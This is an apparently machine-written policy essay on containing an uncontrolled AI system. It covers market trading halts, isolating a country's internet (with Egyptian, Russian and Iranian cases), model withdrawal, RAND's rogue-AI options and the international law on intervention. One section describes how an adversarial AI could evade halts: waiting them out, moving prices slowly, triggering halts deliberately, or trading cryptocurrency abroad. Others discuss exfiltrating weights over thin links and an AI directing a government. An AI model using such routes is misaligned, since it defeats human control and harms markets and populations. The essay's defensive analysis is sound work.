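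The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance on model risk management applies to commercial and cooperative banks, non-bank lenders, credit information companies and several other kinds of institution (*RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’*, 2026). The draft does not specify what should trigger a suspension, how quickly it must take effect or whether lenders with the same faulty model should stop using it together. It therefore gives each lender a way to shut off its own model but creates no equivalent of the market-wide circuit breaker.

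Hindustan Times relayed reports in November 2026 that several American banks were restricting what their AI agents could access and reviewing how to stop agents that exceeded their authority. The article named no banks and gave no details of the restrictions. It also quoted Stuart Russell's warning that losses of control, so far confined to computer networks, "could easily occur in financial markets".

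### How an AI system could get around a halt

The flash crash is the best case for copying market halts, because the programs involved were not trying to defeat the pause. An adversarial system would try, and the simplest way is to wait, since the 15-minute limit is public and exchanges reopen on schedule whether or not anyone has found the cause. OpenAI's first clean-up in July 2026 had a similar weakness, because the company restarted its cyber tests with the same model and agents reached the internet again the next day.

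Gruetzemacher suggests that systems should return from a halt in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until people have verified that the threat is gone. Exchanges do something milder when they reopen shares through an auction. For AI agents, safe mode could mean reading data and proposing actions that people carry out. The pause would then end when staff had finished their checks rather than at a fixed time.

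A system could also move a price too slowly to trigger a halt. If it pushed a share down by 1% a minute, the price would stay about 2.5% below its five-minute average, well inside the 5% band, yet the share would lose 45% of its value in an hour. A second limit based on the day's opening price would catch this, but it would also halt trading in shares that had fallen for good reasons, such as a failed drug trial.

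An AI system could also cause a halt deliberately. Knight's faulty server accidentally moved the prices of 37 shares by more than 10%, and a system trying to stop others from trading a small company's shares could probably do so with much less money. An exchange can limit this by blocking the source of the orders before it halts trading, if it can identify that source.

A trading halt works only on the venues that observe it. According to Backpack Learn, an explanatory site about trading, cryptocurrency markets largely have no circuit breakers because they run around the clock on many separate platforms. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, those platforms forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. An AI system that held cryptocurrency could keep trading it and using it to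 pay for computers even if every stock exchange in New York halted. It could also use accounts at exchanges abroad, over which American regulators have little direct power.

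## Cutting a whole country off from the outside

An AI system in one country has to send data across a border to trade on foreign exchanges, copy itself abroad or hire people there. Governments already know how to close a border to data, payments, goods and travellers. They could use the same measures to contain a loss of control that has spread beyond one firm or sector.

A government that still functions can isolate its own territory. It can order telephone companies to cut their foreign links, send technicians to the cable stations, and decide which hospitals and banks keep a connection. If the government has lost control, or an AI system directs it, other states have to isolate the country. They control only the foreign end of each link, such as a sea cable's landing point abroad, the country's account with a cloud company, or the bank that handles its foreign currency. They cannot decide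 who inside the country gets the remaining electricity and fuel. An AI system that ran the energy ministry could supply its own data centre before the hospitals.

The invented island state lies between these cases, because its ministers no longer control the AI platform but can still ask for help. They could send people to unplug equipment at the cable station and ask foreign companies to close the links from the other end. Their request also gives outsiders firmer legal grounds to act than if nobody with authority could ask.

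### What each measure leaves open

The internet consists of separately run networks that announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If a country's networks withdraw these announcements, or routes, computers elsewhere no longer have a path for sending data to that country. Filtering leaves the routes in place, but equipment at the border discards most of the data and lets approved users' data through.

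| Measure | Who can carry it out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing internet routes | The country's network operators; foreign operators can also refuse its routes | Satellite links, telephone calls abroad, all traffic inside the country |
| Filtering at the border | Whoever controls the gateways | Approved users, and anyone who borrows or steals their access |
| Closing cable landings | Staff at the landing station, or the operator at the other end | Satellites and land cables |
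| Closing satellite links | The satellite company | Other companies' terminals |
| Suspending cloud regions and accounts | The cloud company or model developer | Models that run on computers inside the country, accounts in foreign names |
| Stopping chips and parts | Exporting states and manufacturers | Everything already installed, and smuggling |
| Stopping payments | Foreign banks and card companies | Cash, domestic payments, cryptocurrency |
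| Stopping travel | Border officials, airlines, shipping companies | Everything that travels as data |

An island with one internet cable is the easiest place to cut off. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, about 100,000 people had to rely on limited satellite links for five weeks. Larger countries have many internet suppliers, so outsiders can cut them off only if nearly all of those suppliers act together.

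The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows how hard it is to cut off a whole country from the outside. The EU cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payment messages, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations. Russian cards still worked inside the country because a domestic system had processed those payments since 2015. Two large American internet carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers, but Russian networks stayed online through other carriers. Ukraine also asked ICANN, which oversees the internet's naming system, to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused because it considers itself neutral.

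Satellite links are easier to cut because few companies run them. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near compounds in Myanmar that gangs used for online fraud.

Cutting cables can also harm neighboring countries. Five active cable segments pass through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran. They carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth, but the industry's cable protection committee expects damage there to disrupt communications across the region, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026).

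### Egypt's shutdown and Russia's tests

Governments have imposed most national internet shutdowns to control their own people. None was meant to contain an AI system, but they show what blocking data at a country's border involves.

| Shutdown | What stopped | Length | What still crossed the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Nearly all internet routes, and mobile phones for about a day | 5 days | One provider's traffic for most of that time, and calls to internet providers abroad |
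| Russia, December 2024, three regions | Many foreign websites and apps | About a day | No published measurement |
| Iran, January 2026 | Foreign and domestic internet, telephones | About 20 days, the first 10 almost total | Almost nothing at first |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Foreign internet | 88 days | Less than 1% of normal traffic for most of that time |

Just after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egyptian providers withdrew about 3,500 routes almost at once. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic for the network monitoring company Kentik, writes in *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026) that the withdrawal made Egypt completely unreachable. The cables that cross Egypt between Europe and Asia kept working because the providers had removed only Egypt's own routes. The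 OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at $90 million or more, about $18 million a day.

Russia has prepared for isolation but never tried it nationwide for any length of time. A 2019 law requires internet providers to install equipment that lets the state regulator filter and reroute traffic, and it provides for a national directory of internet names. The government called a test in December 2019 successful but published no measurements. In a December 2024 test, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services, and many of the VPNs used to get past filters also failed. Those regions hold less than 4% of Russia's population, so the test is weak evidence of how Moscow's banks would cope.

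### Iran in 2026

Iran cut the internet for more than five days during protests in November 2019, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (2026). Iran is easier to cut off than most countries because most of its international traffic passes through two gateways.

On 8 January 2026, during another wave of protests, the authorities withdrew all routes for IPv6, the newer kind of internet address. Madory recorded the remaining traffic falling steadily from 16:30 UTC until almost none crossed the border. Domestic networks and telephone services also failed, according to *Total Blackout* (2026) by Filterwatch, a project of the Miaan Group, which campaigns for digital rights in Iran.

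After American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February, Iran cut itself off from the outside internet again but kept its domestic network running, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026). The head of Iran's cyberspace authority says that domestic banking, ride-hailing and messaging work fully without the outside internet, but admits that the domestic network has not reached its targets, according to Report.az's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026).

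Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, calls this shutdown arguably the largest a government has ever ordered. Libya's 2011 shutdown lasted nearly six months, but Iran has 15 times as many people as Libya had then. By mid-April, traffic was slowly growing again as officials approved more users. State media staff and allies of the government received unfiltered "white SIM cards", and phone companies began selling an approved service called Internet Pro.

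An internet connection too slow to be useful to 90 million people could be more than enough for an AI system. Suppose a country normally exchanges one terabit of data a second with the outside world. At 1% of that rate, a 100-gigabyte file of model weights would cross the border in 80 seconds. Over a single satellite link of 20 megabits a second, the file would take about 11 hours, and a short command to an agent abroad would be almost instant.

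The choice of approved users therefore matters more than the total volume. Iran gave access first to officials and state bodies, and an AI system that ran a ministry would get access under the same rule. To contain such a system, a government would have to exclude its own ministries until somebody had checked them. It would also need to watch for mistakes that restore access. On 12 March, one large Iranian operator's users regained the internet for 40 minutes, apparently because a routing fault had removed the block.

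Outsiders can misjudge how isolated a country is. IPinfo (2026), a company that maps internet addresses, found that the number of reachable Iranian addresses fell to about 0.5% of the previous week's level in January. The routes to those addresses stayed in the world's routing tables, so Iran would have seemed online to anyone who checked only the routes. Measurements also disagreed when access returned. On 27 May the monitoring group NetBlocks put Iran's connectivity at about 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at about 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). Observers need to measure the data that crosses a border to judge whether it is closed.

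Restoring access took longer than cutting it off. On 25 May, a special committee voted 9 to 2 to restore access. The next day, as traffic began to return, an administrative court suspended the committee's authority. Officials kept restoring access anyway, but by 28 May traffic had reached only about 60% of its early January level, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). A government that plans to isolate its territory should decide in advance who has the authority to end the isolation.

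### Withdrawing a model within hours

A developer can withdraw a model within hours, faster than most governments can close a border. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an American export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a post with the same title, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

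Anthropic switched both models off for every customer rather than trying to sort people by nationality. Many customers reach such models through other software that calls them automatically, so a firm may depend on one without knowing it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after less than three weeks and that access began to return on 1 July.

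The directive concerned a way to bypass the model's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and nobody had lost control of the model. As a precedent for containment, the case shows how quickly a cooperative developer can act. Cutting off one country would be less disruptive than cutting off everyone, and AI companies already refuse service in some countries, but users could evade the block with VPNs or foreign accounts. The island state's foreign supplier could withhold updates but probably could not switch off a platform that runs in the island's own data centre.

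### RAND's three global options

The best-known study of drastic measures against an uncontrolled AI system is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a system that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. It excludes attempts to deter or persuade the system, as well as more local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres. Vermeer found none of the three options reliable, but some of his objections do not apply if the loss of control is confined to one country.

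**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes at high altitude produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can know how much equipment would fail until a real pulse is set off.

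Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Covering a country the size of Iran would take about 17, and a small island would take one, so the shortage of warheads hardly matters for a single country.

Vermeer's other objections remain. Another nuclear power could mistake the explosion for the start of a war. The explosion might also wreck the power grid that people need while the AI system's shielded computers survived. Damage to neighbours is a bigger objection for a small country, because weaker effects from a single explosion can extend over more than a million square kilometres. Vermeer suggests cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region when responders know where their targets are.

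**Shutting down the internet.** He examines three ways to do this worldwide:

- Make the largest carriers withdraw their routes. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might build new routes through smaller networks.
- Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them American. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but software can use the numerical addresses directly.
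- Disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic and the points where sea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic but could not stop all of it.

The objection that nobody controls enough of the network mostly doesn't apply to a country with few gateways, as Iran showed. It still applies to Germany, which has land borders with nine countries. Closing Germany's largest internet exchange, in Frankfurt, would disrupt traffic across much of Europe. In any country, the AI system would keep running after a shutdown on the computers it already controls, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

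Vermeer describes two specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the system and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative. A hunter that people can reliably control may be too constrained to defeat the system.

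If the fight is confined to one country, outsiders would also have to get the tool into a place they had just cut off, either through a link they reopened or on a device somebody carried in. A tool that spreads by itself could then get out again, as NotPetya did when it spread beyond Ukraine.

Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, so that countries can respond locally and nationally without relying on one global measure. This supports isolating one country rather than acting worldwide, though he did not test how well isolation would work.

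### What isolation costs the people inside

Estimates of the cost of Iran's second shutdown differ more than tenfold. The head of a committee of Iran's chamber of commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, and nearly $80 million a day with indirect effects included, according to Reuters figures in Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. Over 88 days, the larger figure adds up to about $7 billion. In *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, Dovhaniuk puts losses at more than $6 million a day, or about $0.5 billion in all, but gives no clear source. The country was also at war, so neither figure cleanly separates the shutdown's effect from the war's.

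In a survey that the Iranian president's office published in May, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to a business or lower income, 36.1% disruption to education and 30.7% trouble communicating with family and friends. About 16% had noticed no real effect. The office was defending its decision to restore access, so it had a reason to publish these results.

The Los Angeles Times reported that during the shutdown, people in Tehran at times paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly a hundred times the price after access returned. One woman there could barely speak to her sons abroad for months.

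Bitcoin activity in Iran fell to about 20% of its usual level at the start of the internet shutdown and had passed 75% by the end, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). It is unclear from the data whether ordinary households could reach their accounts. This is discouraging for containment, because an uncontrolled AI system could pay helpers abroad over a connection that carries almost nothing else.

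Cutting off goods and money puts lives at risk more directly. From November 2020, during a civil war, Ethiopia's government cut telephone, internet and banking services in Tigray, a region of about six million people. For long periods, little aid got through. The main hospital in the regional capital ran short of insulin and other basic medicines, and people could not withdraw their savings to buy food. Services returned gradually after a peace agreement in November 2022.

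By early December 2026, an American naval blockade was limiting Iran's oil exports, and some border crossings with neighbouring countries had closed. Tehran had two-hour power cuts three times a week, and officials warned of shortages of heating gas and possibly bread, according to El Nuevo Día's *La guerra agrava la crisis de servicios básicos en Irán* (2026). Months of war also contributed to these shortages. The government remained in power and was asking people to use less. If an AI system directed the government, a blockade could likewise hurt the population long before it affected the data centre running the system.

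Outsiders can reduce the harm of a cutoff by exempting food, medicine and the payments for them. The AI could spread through any exemption, so the safest ones rely on people. Inspectors can check a shipment of insulin, and a foreign bank can pay for it on a signed paper order. One-way links like those used in power plants could carry medical advice and weather forecasts into the country without letting data out.

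Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food and medicine supplies in advance, partly because leaders will hesitate to order isolation if they expect it to kill people. Shorter and narrower cuts also cause less disruption. Since January, the Iranian state company Pars Oil and Gas has regularly withdrawn its own internet routes from about 5 p.m. to 8 a.m., when it presumably needs them least.

### Quarantine and the incentive to report

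Quarantine, long used against epidemics, usually delays their spread. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the travel ban on Wuhan delayed the coronavirus epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already left. It had more effect abroad, cutting imported cases by nearly 80% until mid-February.

A short calculation gives the time that isolation might buy against a self-copying AI system. Suppose the number of copies inside the country doubles every T days, and the rate of escapes is proportional both to the number of copies and to the traffic that still crosses the border. If isolation blocks a share p of the traffic, the rate of escapes takes longer to reach any given level by

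delay = T × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

If the number of copies doubles every three days, blocking 90% of traffic delays their spread out of the country by about 10 days, 99% by about 20 days and 99.9% by about 30 days. The same cut would delay an adversarial system less, because it could use the remaining links deliberately. The delay would be longer if responders inside the country stopped the copies from multiplying.

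The threat of isolation can also discourage governments from reporting an outbreak. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the World Health Organization. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants.

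A government that suspected it was losing control of an AI system would face the same incentive. Suppose reporting the problem would lead to 30 days of isolation at $80 million a day, the higher Iranian estimate, for a total of $2.4 billion. Suppose also that hiding it would carry a 20% chance of a disaster costing the country $10 billion, which prompt outside help would prevent. Hiding the problem would cost $2 billion on average, less than reporting it, so a government that considered only its own losses would stay silent.

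If the same disaster would also cost its neighbours $20 billion, the country's failure to report costs them $4 billion on average. They could pay the country $1 billion to report, which would lower its cost of reporting to $1.4 billion and leave both sides better off. A promise to lift the isolation after 20 days unless inspectors found a reason to extend it would also work, since 20 days of isolation would cost the country $1.6 billion. The promise would do little to encourage reporting if other governments could break it as easily as they closed their borders to southern Africa.

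International health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. Other countries are supposed to restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. The rules carry no penalties, and governments often ignored them during the COVID-19 pandemic. No treaty sets a similar deadline for reporting AI incidents.

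If an AI system already directed a country's government, payments and promises would not persuade that government. Outsiders would have to recognise the AI's direction from their own evidence, such as traffic at the foreign end of the country's cables.

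## When outsiders may lawfully intervene in a country that has lost control

Suppose a neighbouring government concludes from traffic at the foreign end of the island's cable that the AI platform now directs the island's government. The neighbour still may not simply send in engineers to unplug the machines. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. Customary law also prohibits them from coercing one another in matters that each may decide for itself, and from exercising their powers on foreign soil. Gruetzemacher notes that containing a system entrenched across borders will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty.

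Many measures need no special justification, because they affect only what outsiders own or supply:

| Measure against the island | Does it need a special legal ground? |
|---|---|
| A foreign supplier withholds updates, or a government bans chip exports | Usually not, since trade treaties have security exceptions |
| A neighbour closes its end of the cable | Usually not, since members of the International Telecommunication Union may suspend services if they notify the others at once |
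| Foreign specialists delete the platform over the network | Probably, though governments disagree about when remote access violates sovereignty |
| Foreign engineers enter the data centre and switch it off | Yes |
| Missiles destroy the data centre | Yes, and only consent, Security Council authority or self-defence would do |

Two further grounds, countermeasures and necessity, can excuse some acts short of force.

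### Consent, and who can give it

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 20, an act does not wrong a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent.

In the late 1990s, Congo's government let Ugandan troops operate in the east of the country to deal with rebels near the border. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 2005 that this consent was not open-ended, that Congo could withdraw it without any formal procedure, and that it had done so by 8 August 1998. If the island's ministers invite foreign engineers, they should therefore write down which building the engineers may enter, which machines they may stop, what data they may copy and when they must leave.

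The invitation may be false. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can normally speak for their country without written authority, but the platform already issues orders in the government's name and could forge an invitation or cancel a real one. A foreign ambassador would therefore need to hear the request from a minister in person, and even then the minister might be repeating false information from the platform. Under treaty law, a state can escape an agreement that another state obtained by fraud. A lawyer could argue by analogy that deception by a machine also invalidates consent, but that argument is untested.

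Some lawyers think only a government in effective control of its territory can invite foreign forces. That would bar ministers whose police no longer receive their orders from asking for help, but practice is more flexible. In January 2017 Adama Barrow, who had won The Gambia's election, took his oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal because his predecessor refused to leave office. West African troops entered at his invitation, and few governments objected. In 2014 Russia produced a letter in which Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who had fled, asked for Russian troops, but most governments rejected it.

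The island's ministers are in a position closer to Barrow's, since no other group of people claims to be the government and international law does not recognise an AI system as one. If foreign diplomats could not reach any minister, they would have to follow the constitutional line of succession or turn to a parliament that could still meet in person.

A country could also consent in advance. Under Article 4(h) of its founding treaty, the African Union may intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. A similar AI treaty could list the triggers and the permitted actions. But an AI system that controlled a country's ministries could send a notice withdrawing consent, so the treaty should require officials to withdraw in person and after a delay. Lawyers would dispute whether advance consent could justify force against a government that objected at the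 time.

### Authority from the Security Council

The UN Security Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists (Article 39 of the UN Charter). If it finds one, it can order states to interrupt trade and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" (Article 41), which would cover internet cables. It can also authorise force (Article 42). Its orders override other treaties, so a company or government that followed an order to cut off the country would have a strong defence.

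In the *Tadić* case (1995), the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the UN Security Council has wide but not unlimited discretion, and that a conflict inside one state can threaten the peace. The threat need not be caused by people. In September 2014 the Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The same resolution called on states to lift general travel restrictions, because isolating the affected countries was hampering the response.

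The Council can move quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, although it took almost four months to authorise force. Such resolutions need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are permanent members, and their companies develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Either could veto action against itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on proposals for peaceful settlement. The General Assembly could then recommend measures but could not order them.

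### Self-defence against an attack that nobody ordered

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Any response must be necessary and proportionate, and the defending state must report it to the Security Council.

Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if it kills or destroys as a conventional weapon would. If the island's platform shut down a neighbour's hospitals and patients died, the neighbour could argue that it had suffered an armed attack. It would have almost no basis for that argument if the platform only copied itself onto the neighbour's servers, although removing the copies at that stage might do the most to contain the loss of control.

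Lawyers also have to decide whether an armed attack requires human intent. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ counted against the United States the lack of proof that Iran had aimed its weapons specifically at American ships. When India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that sovereignty, attribution and the duty of care all depend on identifiable human intent, which autonomous defences already undermine.

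The opposite view is that self-defence does not depend on intent, since Article 51 does not mention it and a dying patient is in the same danger whether or not anyone gave the order. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) notes that evidence of intention may not exist when systems act within seconds, and that international law increasingly relies on objective criteria. The Indian missile is also a weak precedent, because any force used after it landed would have been retaliation, whereas an uncontrolled AI system may still be attacking. The argument for self-defence would be strongest if the attack were continuing and causing physical harm, and the response hit only the machines responsible.

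### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some governments claim that a state that has been attacked by an armed group in another country may strike the group there if that country is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States made this argument to the Security Council in September 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Supporters add that the Council affirmed the right of self-defence after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Ashley Deeks, an American legal scholar, defended the doctrine in 2012 but argued that the victim state should normally seek consent first and give the other state a chance to act. Two judges of the International Court of Justice, Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, thought in 2005 that it would be unreasonable to deny a right of self-defence just because the attackers were not acting for a state.

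Critics reply that the words appear nowhere in the Charter, and that the ICJ's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. In 2016 more than 200 international lawyers signed a statement against such uses of self-defence. Critics also object that the intervening state judges its own case, and that in practice strong states apply the doctrine to weak ones.

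The word "unable" in the "unwilling or unable" doctrine fits the island. But the doctrine concerns where a victim may respond, and it does not establish that an armed attack has happened. States also developed it for organised groups of people. A defender could argue that an AI system is an easier case because no government sympathises with it, but such a government would normally consent to outside intervention. The doctrine matters only when the government refuses or stays silent, which is when outsiders have the least reliable evidence of who is in charge.

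### Is the AI system's act an act of the state?

Countermeasures require an earlier wrong by the state they target. *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* describes two of the ways a cyber operation can be attributed to a state: one of its organs, such as the army, conducted it, or a private group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 7 of the Commission's articles, a state is also responsible for its organs' acts when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

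Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, writes that a state is always responsible when a malfunction of its weapons breaks the law. The same reasoning applies to a platform that a government chose to run its customs and police. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee doubts that this reasoning will hold for systems beyond human control, because the owner may neither know of their acts nor control them. Verfassungsblog (2024) published a reply arguing that existing rules on attribution can cover future systems too.

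Lee has a better case once a system resists. A state does not normally answer for the acts of rebels who fail to take power, and a platform that cancels officials' logins looks more like a rebel than a disobedient clerk. The island could also plead force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance impossible. But a state cannot rely on force majeure if it caused the situation or accepted the risk. The island let go of the staff who knew the old procedures, so both arguments would probably fail.

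The software firm's agents are a simpler case, because no state instructed them and their acts are not attributable to any state. The opposite extreme is a government sending its own agents to attack foreign networks. An article on the law site Just Security warns that if a government lost control of such agents, the conflict could escalate, with much higher stakes than in the Hugging Face case.

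### What the affected country owes its neighbours

A state can also break international law by failing to act. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned shipping, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

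The British navy had swept the mines from the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure them as evidence. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Albania's failure therefore entitled Britain to compensation, but not to remove the danger without Albania's consent.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned a privately owned smelter in Canada whose fumes damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the harm. It also limited the smelter's emissions and ordered equipment to measure them. Courts have developed a duty to prevent significant transboundary harm from such cases. The duty requires a state to take reasonable care with the means it has, but not to guarantee that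 it will prevent the harm.

According to another article on Just Security, the duty of care arguably extends to AI agents that a state allows companies to develop and deploy on its territory. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, also lists preventing cross-border harm among governments' existing obligations, and notes that international law does not bind companies directly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, deriving an obligation to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and human rights law.

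Reasonable care by the island would have meant keeping manual procedures and a physical switch. After it lost control, it could do much less, but it could still send someone to warn its neighbours.

The Soviet Union did not warn other countries when the Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. Under a companion treaty, a state can request help and has overall direction of that help on its own territory. That arrangement would need changing for AI, because the directions might come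 from the AI system itself.

Silence remains possible. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident there.

### Countermeasures

If the island has broken a duty, an injured neighbour may suspend obligations it owes the island, for example by freezing payments that a treaty guarantees. Under Articles 49 to 52, such countermeasures must aim to make the state comply, must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state should normally demand compliance first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. In the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case (1997), Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the Danube. The ICJ held that the diversion was disproportionate.

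Countermeasures are suited to a government that could stop the system but refuses, perhaps because the system earns it money, and they do little when a government can no longer comply. Pressuring the island's ministers would add to their difficulties without restoring their logins.

### Necessity and the Torrey Canyon

Necessity is the only one of the five grounds that requires neither permission nor a wrongdoer. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the situation cannot plead it. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm (one that no state may set aside), such as the ban on aggression.

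The best-known example is the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil. It ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, in March 1967. Salvage failed and the ship broke up, so British aircraft bombed it to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal theory for the bombing but cited the extreme danger and the failure of other means, and no government protested.

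Two years later, governments agreed a convention on such cases. A coastal state may now act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a shipping accident. It must consult the ship's flag state first, except in extreme urgency, and may seek advice from independent experts. Its measures must be proportionate, and it must pay compensation if it goes beyond what was reasonably necessary. An AI convention could copy all of this. But the wreck lay outside any state's territory and no community depended on it, whereas the data centre is on the island's own territory and handles its pension payments and police dispatch.

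Hungary also pleaded necessity in the Danube case because it feared for its drinking water. The ICJ accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain, but found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain. That standard would be hard to meet for AI, since experts disagree about how dangerous an uncontrolled system would become.

If a neighbour remotely deleted the island's platform, a court would ask whether closing the cable would have been enough and what happened to welfare payments afterwards. The neighbour would have a much stronger case if it provided a substitute payment system. The state whose company supplied the platform might be unable to plead necessity, because its failure to supervise the company could count as contributing to the emergency.

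### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, want to stop dangerous projects earlier. They argue that a state racing to build AI vastly better than humans will either lose control of it, which endangers every state, or keep control and be able to dominate the others. Its rivals have reason to disable the project either way. Large data centres are hard to protect, so any state that races should expect sabotage, and this should deter them all from trying. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

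Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks (which they consider probably unnecessary), and finally wider hostilities. To keep this standoff stable, they want governments to tell one another about the ladder, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also mention joint off-switches.

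Deterrence works only on people who can still decide to stop. Once a state has lost control of an AI, sabotage can serve only to contain it, and could hinder staff trying to regain control. A joint off-switch is the most useful part of the proposal for a localized loss of control, because the states involved would have agreed to it in advance.

### Replies on evidence, escalation and law

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and that its threats may not be credible. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a training run that is about to produce a dangerous system may look like any other from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could check a site without revealing its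 secrets, but they call the idea speculative.

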